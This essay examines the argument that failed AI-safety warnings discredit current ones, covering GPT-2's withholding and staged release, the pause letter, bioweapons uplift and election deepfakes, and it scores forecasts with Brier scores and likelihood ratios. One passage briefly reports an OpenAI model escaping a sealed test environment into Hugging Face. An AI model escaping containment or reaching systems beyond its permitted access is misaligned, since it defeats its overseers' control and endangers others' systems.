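# Failed AI warnings cited against safety experts: GPT-2, bioweapons, the pause letter and the 2024 election deepfakes

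## The four warnings and the argument built on them

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from people misusing it or from systems slipping out of human control. People who work on it have given public warnings for years. Critics answer that the earlier warnings did not come true, so the present ones deserve little weight. Four examples recur: OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back a language model called GPT-2, the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI training, predictions that AI would soon help people make biological weapons, and the expectation that AI-made fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections.

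The argument became prominent again in September 2026. On September 8, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, described these events as the latest round of "AI doomsaying", and many other commentators agreed.

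### The four warnings

GPT-2 was an early large language model, an AI system that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and so can write and answer questions. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. According to Fortune (2025), many academic researchers thought the claimed risk was overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI released the full version before the end of the year.

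The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the pause letter in March 2023. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others in technology signed it. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It warned very broadly of "profound risks to society and humanity", including machine minds that might one day replace people.

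Of the many warnings about biological weapons, Amodei's is the one that gave a timeframe. On 25 July 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that within two to three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He feared what is technically called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. A chatbot gives a lot of uplift if it talks a novice past the step where novices usually fail, and none if it only recites what any library holds. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still lists bioterrorism among the serious risks and links to the 2023 testimony as an example of the regulation Anthropic has argued for.

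A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Ahead of 2024, when many countries held elections, politicians, officials, journalists, researchers and executives warned that deepfakes could deceive voters or destroy their trust in the result. This example has no single source text, and some of the statements critics might cite do not mention elections. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told ABC News that he was "particularly worried that these models could be used for large-scale disinformation", and Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cited the remark in April 2023 as an example of alarm.

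### Who makes the argument, and what they cite

That Techdirt article, by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, is an early case. Writing only weeks after the pause letter appeared, she called the people behind it "doomers", the critics' word for those who expect AI to end in catastrophe. She objected that the letter offered no evidence of an unprecedented existential risk. She closed by asking whether the doomers would "ever admit they were wrong" if no catastrophe came, and answered that they would not. She names and quotes one of the four examples, but she accuses the people behind it of a failure that had not yet happened.

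A few months later the libertarian magazine Reason ran the argument in something close to its full form, under the line "Doomsayers have a long track record of being wrong." Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, builds that record from four prophecies:

- Bertrand Russell told Playboy in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century.
- The biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s.
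- S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution expected three quarters of animal species to be gone before 2000.
- The geologist Colin Campbell foresaw war and starvation after a peak in oil production around 2022.

Bailey concludes from these four failed warnings that readers should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt", though none of the four is about AI. He quotes the pause letter at some length as the new warning that the old failures are supposed to discredit.

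By December 2024, enough powerful AI models had been released for people to cite them when complaining of false alarms. At the DealBook Summit, a New York Times business conference, the columnist Kevin Roose moderated a panel of technologists and remarked that "there's a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He said people were starting to discount the predictions because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was describing this reaction rather than endorsing it. He mentioned none of the four examples and quoted no prediction. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said people had also thought trains and electricity were the end of the world.

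The best-known statement of the argument came from inside the US government. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, posted about 600 words on X declaring that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The timing helped, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 days earlier and many users found it disappointing in daily use. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the people who think AI is moving too slowly saw this as a fresh chance to change how Washington approaches safety.

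Sacks's post is mostly about predictions other than the four warnings. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, its target is a scenario in which one leading model suddenly improves itself into artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and leaves every competitor behind. Sacks countered that the top models were clustering around similar test scores and that companies kept leapfrogging each other. He added that forecasts of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself", since models still needed people to prompt them and check their output. The long extracts in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* deal with competition, open-source models and the danger of monopoly. They do not mention GPT-2, bioweapons, the pause letter, election deepfakes or any named person's dated forecast. The post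 was also more cautious than its headline. Sacks wrote that the industry had avoided a monopoly "so far", and that the race was dynamic enough that "this could change".

It would therefore be a mistake to cite the Sacks post as a finding against any of the four warnings. Sacks has since turned to other arguments. By September 2026 he was chairman of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and he told reporters for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." His reply to Amodei, which the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quoted with approval, was mostly about motive. He argued that AI companies face heavy liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, so slowing down in favour of reliability is "simply good business", and that they should stop pretending they need anyone's permission to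 do it. That may be a fair criticism of Amodei, but it does not depend on whether anyone's earlier predictions failed.

One critic does cite GPT-2 directly. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and got into the data platform Hugging Face, the researcher John Thickstun wrote *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026) for The Guardian. He recalls being annoyed by the 2019 GPT-2 announcement because "the risks seemed overblown" and researchers without access to the model could learn little about it. He criticises OpenAI's judgement of risk and its taste for publicity, and he thinks investors hear "powerful" whenever the company says "dangerous". He does not compare a prediction that had a deadline with its outcome.

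The opinion pieces that followed Coxon's resignation lean on the record in general terms:

- Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, appeared on September 14 under a summary line about people who work in AI: "most of their predictions have been wrong". The examples he develops are the new extinction estimate and, from the optimists' side, the forecast by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. One of the four does turn up, on the opposite side of the ledger, because Ball counts "deepfake subversion of democracy" among the dangers that are real and present.
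- Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, wrote on September 17 that the history of technology is "littered with such apocalyptic warnings". He offers SATAN, an early internet security tool that was supposed to bring fraud and chaos to financial markets, and the millennium bug, on which he worked in the British Cabinet Office. The second is an odd choice. By his own account aircraft did not crash at midnight "because we were on top of it", so the warning may have helped to prevent the harm.
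- Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the next day, drew on a century of failed predictions of war, among them Hans Morgenthau's belief in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards a third world war.
- Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, writing on October 8 for a British group that campaigns against AI, lists old alarms about jobs, extinction and loss of control and says that "None of that has come to pass." For the claim that the industry once called unimaginable risks imminent, he links to a newspaper report on the May 2023 statement in which AI leaders named extinction as a risk. That statement gave no date.

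Ball returned to the subject in October with a stronger article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He points out that people have warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to a 2025 book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asks why journalists treat the people who build AI as the natural authorities on where it leads. His case doesn't depend on the warning having failed, which its age alone wouldn't show.

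Some critics of the extinction scenario also worry about the record of failed warnings. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed extinction by 2030 but insisted that AI poses many other real risks. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he fears that overselling has set up a "boy-who-cried wolf situation".

These critics use the four examples much less than the examples' reputation would suggest. The pause letter comes up in 2023, when it was still a new warning, and Thickstun mentions GPT-2. It is hard to find a piece that quotes a safety expert's dated prediction about AI and gives the outcome. The GPT-2 story does circulate on social media as a stock charge, usually shortened to the claim that OpenAI once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

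### The argument in premises

Since the critics seldom spell the reasoning out, it helps to do it for them. Call it the argument from failed warnings:

1. Safety experts predicted that a specified harm would happen by a certain time.
2. It did not happen.
3. Such failures show poor judgement about AI risk.

Conclusion: the present warnings of safety experts deserve little weight.

The first two premises can be checked against the record, case by case. Premise 1 is true only if somebody named a harm and a time, and much of what people remember as prediction was a request, a precaution or an expression of worry. The six months in the pause letter, for instance, were the length of the proposed pause, and the letter didn't predict a disaster at the end of them. Roose's version has the same problem, because a release that fails to end the world counts against a forecaster only if the forecaster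 said that this release would, or might well, end it. Premise 3 is a claim about what a bad record shows, and it could be false even if every warning on the list had failed.

Bailey's version is broader, because the failed predictions he cites were about famine and oil. It needs a different third premise, roughly that people are bad at foreseeing catastrophe, which he states himself. That makes his argument harder to refute with facts about AI, and it also means the argument isn't specifically about safety experts.

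"Safety experts" here means researchers, laboratory employees and campaigners who work on preventing serious harm from AI and speak publicly about it. They include academics, company executives such as Amodei, and full-time campaigners such as Yudkowsky, and they often disagree with one another and have different things to gain. Critics define the group to suit their argument. Weiss-Blatt grouped Altman, who sells AI, with Yudkowsky, who wants it shut down. Jones writes of "Tech Bros" and also holds Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam against them.

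Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, objects to treating the warnings as company talk. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Most of these researchers are not safety experts in the sense used here, because they answered questions about the problem but do not work on it. Still, their view did not come from OpenAI's press office in 2019, and they are not responsible for a mistake made there.

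Some of the four warnings came partly or mostly from people who were not AI safety experts. Wozniak, one of the most quoted signatories of the pause letter, made his career in personal computers. Many of the people who expected deepfakes to upset the 2024 elections were politicians, election officials and reporters. If they were wrong, that reflects mainly on their own judgment, not on that of safety experts.

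For the argument to work against a warning given in 2026, then, the person giving the warning should have some connection with the ones that failed. Coxon has almost none, since he is 27 and was about twenty when OpenAI held back GPT-2. If the argument works against anyone, it should work against Amodei, who was a senior research leader at OpenAI in February 2019, gave the bioweapons testimony in 2023, and is now asking the whole industry to slow down.

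## What makes a warning wrong, premature or misdescribed

Both sides of this argument often understate how hard it is to tell whether a warning came true. Most warnings contain several claims, and some can prove right while others prove wrong. The harm may also come late, someone may act in time to prevent it, or critics may misstate what the speaker said.

### The parts of a warning

Suppose that in 2020 an engineer tells a town council that its old dam has a 20 percent chance of bursting within three years and flooding the lower streets, unless the council repairs the spillway. The dam is invented, but the warning has all six parts that matter:

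- a speaker (the engineer)
- an event (the dam bursts)
- a severity (the lower streets flood)
- a probability (20 percent)
- a date (within three years)
- a condition (the council does not repair the spillway)

Real warnings often lack a probability, a date or a condition, and people who repeat a warning tend to drop whichever of these it had.

There are five verdicts such a warning can earn:

- Wrong: what happened, or evidence available at the time, contradicts the claim as the speaker made it. If the engineer had said flatly that the unrepaired dam would burst by 2023, and it was still standing in 2024, he was wrong. If inspection records in his own office already showed a sound dam, nobody needed to wait until 2024 to say so.
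- Premature: the harm or the capability did arrive, but later than the speaker stated or implied. The dam bursts in 2026.
- Misdescribed: critics attribute to the speaker a claim he did not make. The local paper reports that he "predicted a flood this winter".
- Untested: the deadline has not passed, or the condition did not hold.
- Averted: measures that people took in response to the warning prevented the harm.

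Two of these labels are easy to abuse. A warner whose deadline has passed may say that he was merely early, but a warning is premature only if the flood eventually comes, and until then the dated claim is wrong. "Averted" is even more tempting to misuse. If the council repairs the spillway and the dam holds, the engineer will want the credit, but he warned of what would happen without repairs, so his warning is so far untested. Calling it "averted" requires evidence that the dam would otherwise have burst, such as the repair crew finding the spillway half gone.

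A warning is misdescribed if critics reported it inaccurately. The original warning still has to be judged separately, because critics can misquote a warning that was also wrong.

Different parts of a warning can also deserve different verdicts. If the dam bursts in 2026 and floods only a football pitch, the engineer was premature about the date and wrong about the severity. Someone who warned about the 2024 elections could have been right that deepfakes would circulate but wrong that they would change a result.

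### A hard case: the Y2K bug

The Y2K computer bug, which Pitcher listed among his false alarms, is hard to classify under any set of definitions. So many people worked to prevent the disaster that its absence could mean either that the warning was wrong or that their work succeeded.

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. On 1 January 2000, many systems would therefore read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest and expiry dates, or stop working. By the late 1990s, people feared power cuts, grounded aircraft and lost bank balances. Companies and governments checked and repaired their systems. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the cost at about $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong when the date came.

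Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, complains that people now use Y2K to argue for ignoring expert warnings, such as those about climate change. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) anticipated this reaction in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?*, where he imagined a medieval town that hired rat preventers at great expense before the year 1000, saw no rats, and called the preventers in to explain the bill.

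Some systems clearly would have failed. In mid-1998, by Thomas's account, a Swedish nuclear utility tested its reactor's computers by setting them to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried the same at an assembly plant and found that the security system would let nobody in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 used dates, and 4 percent of those, about three machines, had faults, though Kraft regarded every one as critical to food safety. Where testers missed a fault, people sometimes came to harm. A pathology computer that served nine British hospitals began to miscalculate mothers' ages in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

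The sceptics' best evidence comes from places that did much less to prepare for Y2K. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points to Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British taskforce told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but little went wrong in either country. Small firms and schools that had made no preparations reopened in January with few problems.

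Defenders of the repair work have several replies. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much repair was done in the last two months of 1999 and how much multinational companies did for their host countries. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software patches distributed worldwide protected people who had done nothing themselves. Latecomers could also skip work that had turned out to be pointless. Quiggin answers that if Italy could free-ride so cheaply, Australia should have done the same instead of spending a reported $12 billion.

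That is a good answer, but Italy is a weaker comparison than he suggests. According to figures Thomas reproduces, Italy spent about $97 per telephone line on Y2K in 1999, against $195 in the United States. By that rough measure, Italy did about half as much. It also did the work late, when automated tools had cut the cost of a repair from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents. The small firms are better evidence, because many of them seem to have waited for something to break and then fixed it. Quiggin calls this "fix on failure" and thinks it would have worked for everything except a few critical systems.

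The warnings about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment, were the least accurate. In late 1998 and early 1999, the projected failure rate was 2 to 3 percent. The Senate Special Committee reported that tests had lowered the figure to 0.001 percent by the last quarter of 1999, so the first estimate was at least two thousand times too high. Quiggin argues that people could have worked this out sooner, because changing the battery would reset such a chip's date and break any device that relied on the date.

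He makes a similar point about timing. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would come during 1999, as systems began to handle dates in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so the sensible forecast for 2000 was almost no failures. When a warning implies early trouble, people can check it before the deadline.

The verdict on Y2K therefore depends on whose warning one picks:

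- John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's Y2K work, gave an interview for the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). He said that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". Everyone did not stop, so the sweeping version is untested. For banks and payrolls "averted" is fair: Los Angeles County, for one, estimated that about 60 percent of its systems would have stopped. Koskinen also said that the government had forecast no major national failures, given the repairs, and that forecast came true. Anyone who quotes only his first remark as a failed prediction has misdescribed it.
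- Ed Yourdon, a well-known writer on programming, declared in March 1998 that the US government as people knew it "will fail on 1/1/2000. Period." The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who preserved the quotation, notes that Yourdon softened his stance in October 1999. The original claim was wrong.
- Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, saw a 70 percent chance of a serious recession, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998). He can't easily plead that the repairs averted it. They were already under way when he chose the number, and he chose it because he doubted they would finish in time.

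A writer in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, complained that pundits like the economist Yardeni knew too little about the technology to predict anything, good or bad. Yardeni's wrong prediction is weak evidence about the programmers who found real faults. The same writer was even more annoyed by people who concluded afterwards that the repair money was wasted.

Nobody has settled how much of the Y2K spending was necessary. Most of the people who have judged it had a stake. Koskinen ran the American effort, Thomas led the Y2K business at the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had published his scepticism in 1999. Australia's official account of the programme was 17 pages long and did not try to weigh costs against benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

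### Forecasts and precautions

A forecast is a claim that an event will happen, or has a stated chance of happening, by a given time, such as "This model will cause a wave of fraud by December." A precaution is a step against a possible harm, such as keeping the model back while researchers look for signs of misuse, and it may be justified even if the harm is unlikely. Much of the Y2K dispute is about whether the precautions were worth the money, and we can't settle that just from the fact that little went wrong at the new year.

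In the dam example, suppose the repair costs 1 unit and removes the danger completely, while a flood would cost 100 units. If the chance of a flood is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100 × *p*. The repair is the better choice when that exceeds 1, which happens at any probability above 1 percent.

If a hundred towns had such dams, each with a 5 percent chance of a flood, repairing them all would cost 100 and prevent about five floods, which would have cost 500. In the other towns, about ninety-five of them, the dam would have held anyway, and the residents could accurately say that they paid for nothing. Every council would still have made the right decision. When harms are rare and large, good judgement therefore leads to many precautions followed by no harm, although too much caution would produce a similar record.

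Katja Grace, a researcher who studies expectations about AI, argues that people guarding a flock from wolves should raise the alarm quite a few times for every real attack. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted alarm, she says, up to ninety-nine false alarms per attack are worth accepting. She also points out that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who was openly worried about something that turned out fine. She thinks this makes those who see real risks afraid to mention them.

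A false alarm may do more harm than the wasted walk up the hill, because villagers may take the next alarm less seriously. Suppose each false alarm does 4 units of damage to the next one, on top of the 1 unit for turning out. The break-even probability then rises from 1 percent to nearly 5 percent. Nobody knows how much a false AI warning damages later ones, but the damage is unlikely to be zero, and it is presumably greater when the people who gave the warning won't discuss why it was false.

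Quiggin points out that the simple sum leaves out any cheaper precaution that nobody considered. Suppose a partial repair costs 0.2 and removes 90 percent of the danger. The full repair costs another 0.8 to remove the last tenth, which is worth it only if the chance of a flood is above 8 percent. At 5 percent, the council should do only the partial repair. This is roughly his case against the Y2K programme. He would have fixed the critical systems thoroughly and watched the rest.

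He also explains why organisations overspend. An official who recommended doing less risked heavy blame if it failed and could expect little thanks if it worked. Recommending everything carried almost no risk, because a quiet new year could always be counted as a success. People who warn about AI face some of the same incentives, and the calculation about wolves doesn't remove them.

### Scoring a probability

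We still need to judge the engineer's estimate of 20 percent. Suppose a second, sceptical engineer had put the chance of a burst within three years at 2 percent. The council repairs nothing, and the dam holds. This contradicts neither estimate, but the sceptic's was closer to the outcome, and standard scoring methods can measure by how much.

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast, a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

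- The warner scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04.
- The sceptic scores (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004.

Some authors add the scores for both outcomes, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) does, which doubles the figures to 0.08 and 0.0008. The same paper proves that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Without the doubling, if the true chance was 20 percent, the warner's expected score is 0.16 and the sceptic's is 0.19. If it was 2 percent, the warner's is 0.05 and the sceptic's is 0.02.

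The sceptic's score on the dam is a hundred times better than the warner's, but that doesn't settle which forecast was better, because both expected a quiet outcome and this is only one case. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities will not score zero unless every event is either certain to happen or certain not to.

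A likelihood ratio better shows how much the outcome should change a reader's view of the two forecasters. It compares the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. The warner gave "no burst" 80 percent and the sceptic gave it 98 percent, so a reader should multiply their earlier odds that the warner is the better judge by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. The table shows the result for a reader who began at 50–50.

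| What happened | Odds on the warner multiplied by | Chance that the warner is the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| One miss at 20 percent | 0.82 | 45 percent |
| Five independent misses at 20 percent | 0.36 | 27 percent |
| One miss at 90 percent | 0.10 | 9 percent |
| One hit at 20 percent | 10 | 91 percent |

One confident miss does a warner much more damage than five cautious ones. After a single hit, the warner could miss eleven more times and still be very slightly ahead.

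The same calculations give Yardeni's 70 percent forecast a score of 0.49 and, against a rival who had said 10 percent, cut his odds to a third of what they were. That is a serious miss, but one miss hardly proves he was a fool. To his credit, he made it easy to tell whether he was wrong. On 3 January 2000, he promised that if the next few days stayed calm, "I'll say I was wrong", according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely* (2005).

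The Brier score and the likelihood ratio can disagree about which forecaster did better. Suppose a warner gives each of ten separate dams a 20 percent chance of bursting, a sceptic gives each 2 percent, and one bursts. The sceptic's average Brier score is slightly better, at 0.096 to the warner's 0.100 (lower is better). The likelihood ratio favours the warner by about 1.6 to 1, because the sceptic thought the one burst so improbable. *The problem with the Brier score* argues on such grounds that forecasters should use likelihood instead. Likelihood seems the better guide for rare disasters, since it heavily penalises people who nearly rule out something that then happens.

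Neither number should be taken at face value. Five misses multiply the odds by 0.36 only if they are independent. If five people warned of the same event after reading the same article, they made something closer to one mistake. People also choose what to predict. Someone who only ever forecasts that the sun will rise will get a better raw Brier score than anyone who tries to predict a novel technology. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that forecasters can get a good raw score by picking easy questions, and corrects for this by comparing people who answered the same question.

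The Brier score also ignores severity. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that it gives the same penalty to forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount, though a town that underestimates a flood is much worse off than one that overestimates it. The repair cost 1 and the harm it would prevent was 100, so it was worth buying at any probability above 1 percent, and even the sceptic's estimate was 2 percent. Both engineers should have told the council to fix the dam, and whichever turned out to be the better forecaster would have been wrong to call the repair a waste.

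### Warnings that nobody can score

This arithmetic doesn't work on an undated warning that something "could" happen, or that there is a "substantial risk" of it. Critics fairly object that such a warning can't be proved wrong. An engineer who says a dam "could" burst will claim he saw it coming if it does, and can reply that he only said "could" if it stands for a century. Grace concedes the difficulty and doesn't want alarmists to have an excuse for any number of alarms. She proposes collecting the predictions of people and movements in detail and scoring them properly.

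A warning that is too vague to check can't be proved wrong, but it also shouldn't earn the person who gave it any credit, because it could not have failed. Critics can't say that the same warning was both too vague to check and a failure. If they add a date or a degree of certainty that the warning didn't contain, and then say it failed, they have misdescribed it.

Even when a warning gives no probability, a reader can sometimes estimate a range for how much a miss should count against it. If "substantial risk" meant 5 percent, a miss multiplies the warner's odds of being right, relative to a sceptic who said 2 percent, by 0.97, which barely changes them. If it meant 60 percent, the multiplier is 0.41. The phrase could mean either, so the reader has to find out which was meant before holding the miss against the speaker. The speaker's request can help settle this. Somebody who demands that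 a town evacuate tonight has implied a date, and probably a high probability, even without stating them. A request for another inspection implies much less.

A vague warning can also be wrong before any deadline passes, if the evidence at the time was against it. For example, people worried early on that lifts might fail in 2000, but about a year of testing ruled this out.

A warning may be vague because the person giving it honestly doesn't know when a new technology will become dangerous. But Yardeni also faced a new problem, and he still gave a number. In an earlier article, American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*, he insisted "I'm not saying this is inevitable", as most people who warn of disaster do, and he could have stopped there. His critics could hold the number against him, while people who had only said that Y2K could be terrible did not have to take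 anything back.

Many AI warnings can be partly checked. The two to three years in Amodei's bioweapons testimony have passed, so anyone can look at what AI systems could do by the end of that period. But he gave no probability for his "might", and a scoring rule needs one.

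## GPT-2: what OpenAI said in 2019 and what followed

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 listed possible misuses, gave no date or probability for any of them, and acknowledged that holding the model back might be a mistake. The usual charge about GPT-2 rests on the words "too dangerous to release", which do not appear in the announcement.

### The announcement

OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019 under seven names, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then its policy director. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI acknowledged that it repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit,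 about half its attempts were reasonable.

The authors expected such models to lead to writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition. They could also "imagine" four misuses:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money)

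OpenAI said only that it could "imagine" the harmful uses it listed, and the list was about models of this kind, not only GPT-2. Its firmest claim was that AI was making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper, so people would have to become more sceptical of text, as they were already learning to be with images. The worst outcome in the post is an internet with far more lies and abuse, not deaths or machines escaping human control.

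Because of these concerns, OpenAI published only a much smaller version of the model, with a technical paper. It withheld the full model's weights (the learned values of its parameters), the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an "experiment" and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it, and hoped only to limit who did so first and give the field time to talk. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

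Most of this is a precaution, and a year without incident wouldn't refute it. Clark came closest to a forecast in a remark to MIT Technology Review that Datanami (2019) reprinted. He guessed that the technology might mature within a year or two, and said that people could then use it to spread propaganda and other falsehoods. He described only a possibility, but he gave a time window, which ended in February 2021.

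### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The phrase appeared on the first day, 14 February, when The Guardian's headline reported the creators as saying that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release". The Next Web later complained of "a slew of reports" along those lines. Other early headlines did not use the phrase. MIT Technology Review, which had interviewed Clark, ran *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). Vincent's *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (2019), in The Verge, described the model as a step forward that would also bring trouble.

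A day later, The Independent dropped the "may" in its headline for Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. The article quotes only the milder blog post. It also reports a fear of "unstoppable quantities of fabricated news", although the blog post doesn't describe the news as unstoppable. On 17 February, TechCrunch published *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous to Release*, without specifying in the headline who considered it too dangerous.

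When OpenAI published the full model in November, The Verge's headline, as relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*, now attributed the phrase "too dangerous" to OpenAI itself. The story was still circulating in April 2026, when the Hacker News user surprisetalk (2026) linked to an old Slate article about it in *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One commenter wanted somebody to compile all of OpenAI's "classic" moments of this sort.

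The headline phrase "too dangerous to release" is close to what OpenAI said when it withheld the model because people might misuse it, but it leaves out OpenAI's uncertainty. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said afterwards that it hadn't meant reporters to think it knew the model was dangerous. It said it just wasn't sure the model was safe, and that its concern was more about text generators in general.

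OpenAI had a large part in the confusion, though. It briefed selected journalists by email before the announcement, on condition that they all wait until the same day to publish. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had access to the large model while no researcher he knew of did, and concluded that "they intentionally blew it up". Clark more or less acknowledged that the emphasis was deliberate in an interview on the day of the announcement, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil, and said that most manufacturers would not lead their press strategy with the leak, but "that's sort of what we did here". He thought reporters felt that this side of AI got too little coverage, and he hoped a better discussion would follow.

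An article in The Next Web mocked the scare over GPT-2 and called the model "impressive, not terrifying". After a later GPT-2 release, a writer for The Next Web tried it, claimed to be "legitimately terrified for the future of humanity", and called the technology more dangerous than any gun, which was a much stronger warning than anyone at OpenAI had given.

### Nine months, four models

OpenAI added its plan for a "staged release" in May, after a February post that hadn't announced a series of releases. The plan was to publish the model in steps, from the smallest version to the largest, and watch for misuse after each. The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the whole nine months as a staged release, which makes the process look more planned than it was.

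| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8 percent | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23 percent | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50 percent | First version of the report; a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100 percent | A better detector; updated report |

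OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the two smallest models as 117 and 345 million parameters. Meanwhile, it partnered with four outside institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from retrained versions of the model.

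Other people reproduced GPT-2, as OpenAI had expected. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, meant to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to prove it was possible. The head start lasted about six months, since the group's model was out by 29 August, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) mentioned one of its members, Vanya Cohen. By then Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still holding back.

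Some laboratories copied OpenAI's caution instead. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their text generator, Grover, and the AI company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that some researchers still recommended staged release. It also gives a case where the method failed, when someone leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its makers first offered it as a hosted service.

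### What the tests found

In Cornell's first experiment, researchers gave the three largest versions of GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article and had each write 20 continuations. They picked the most readable three or four from each set and showed them to readers. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66 percent of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75 percent, which was not significantly different from the real article's score. In another group, 72 percent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for genuine ones. Selecting the most readable samples made the model look better than its typical output, but a propagandist would also select samples.

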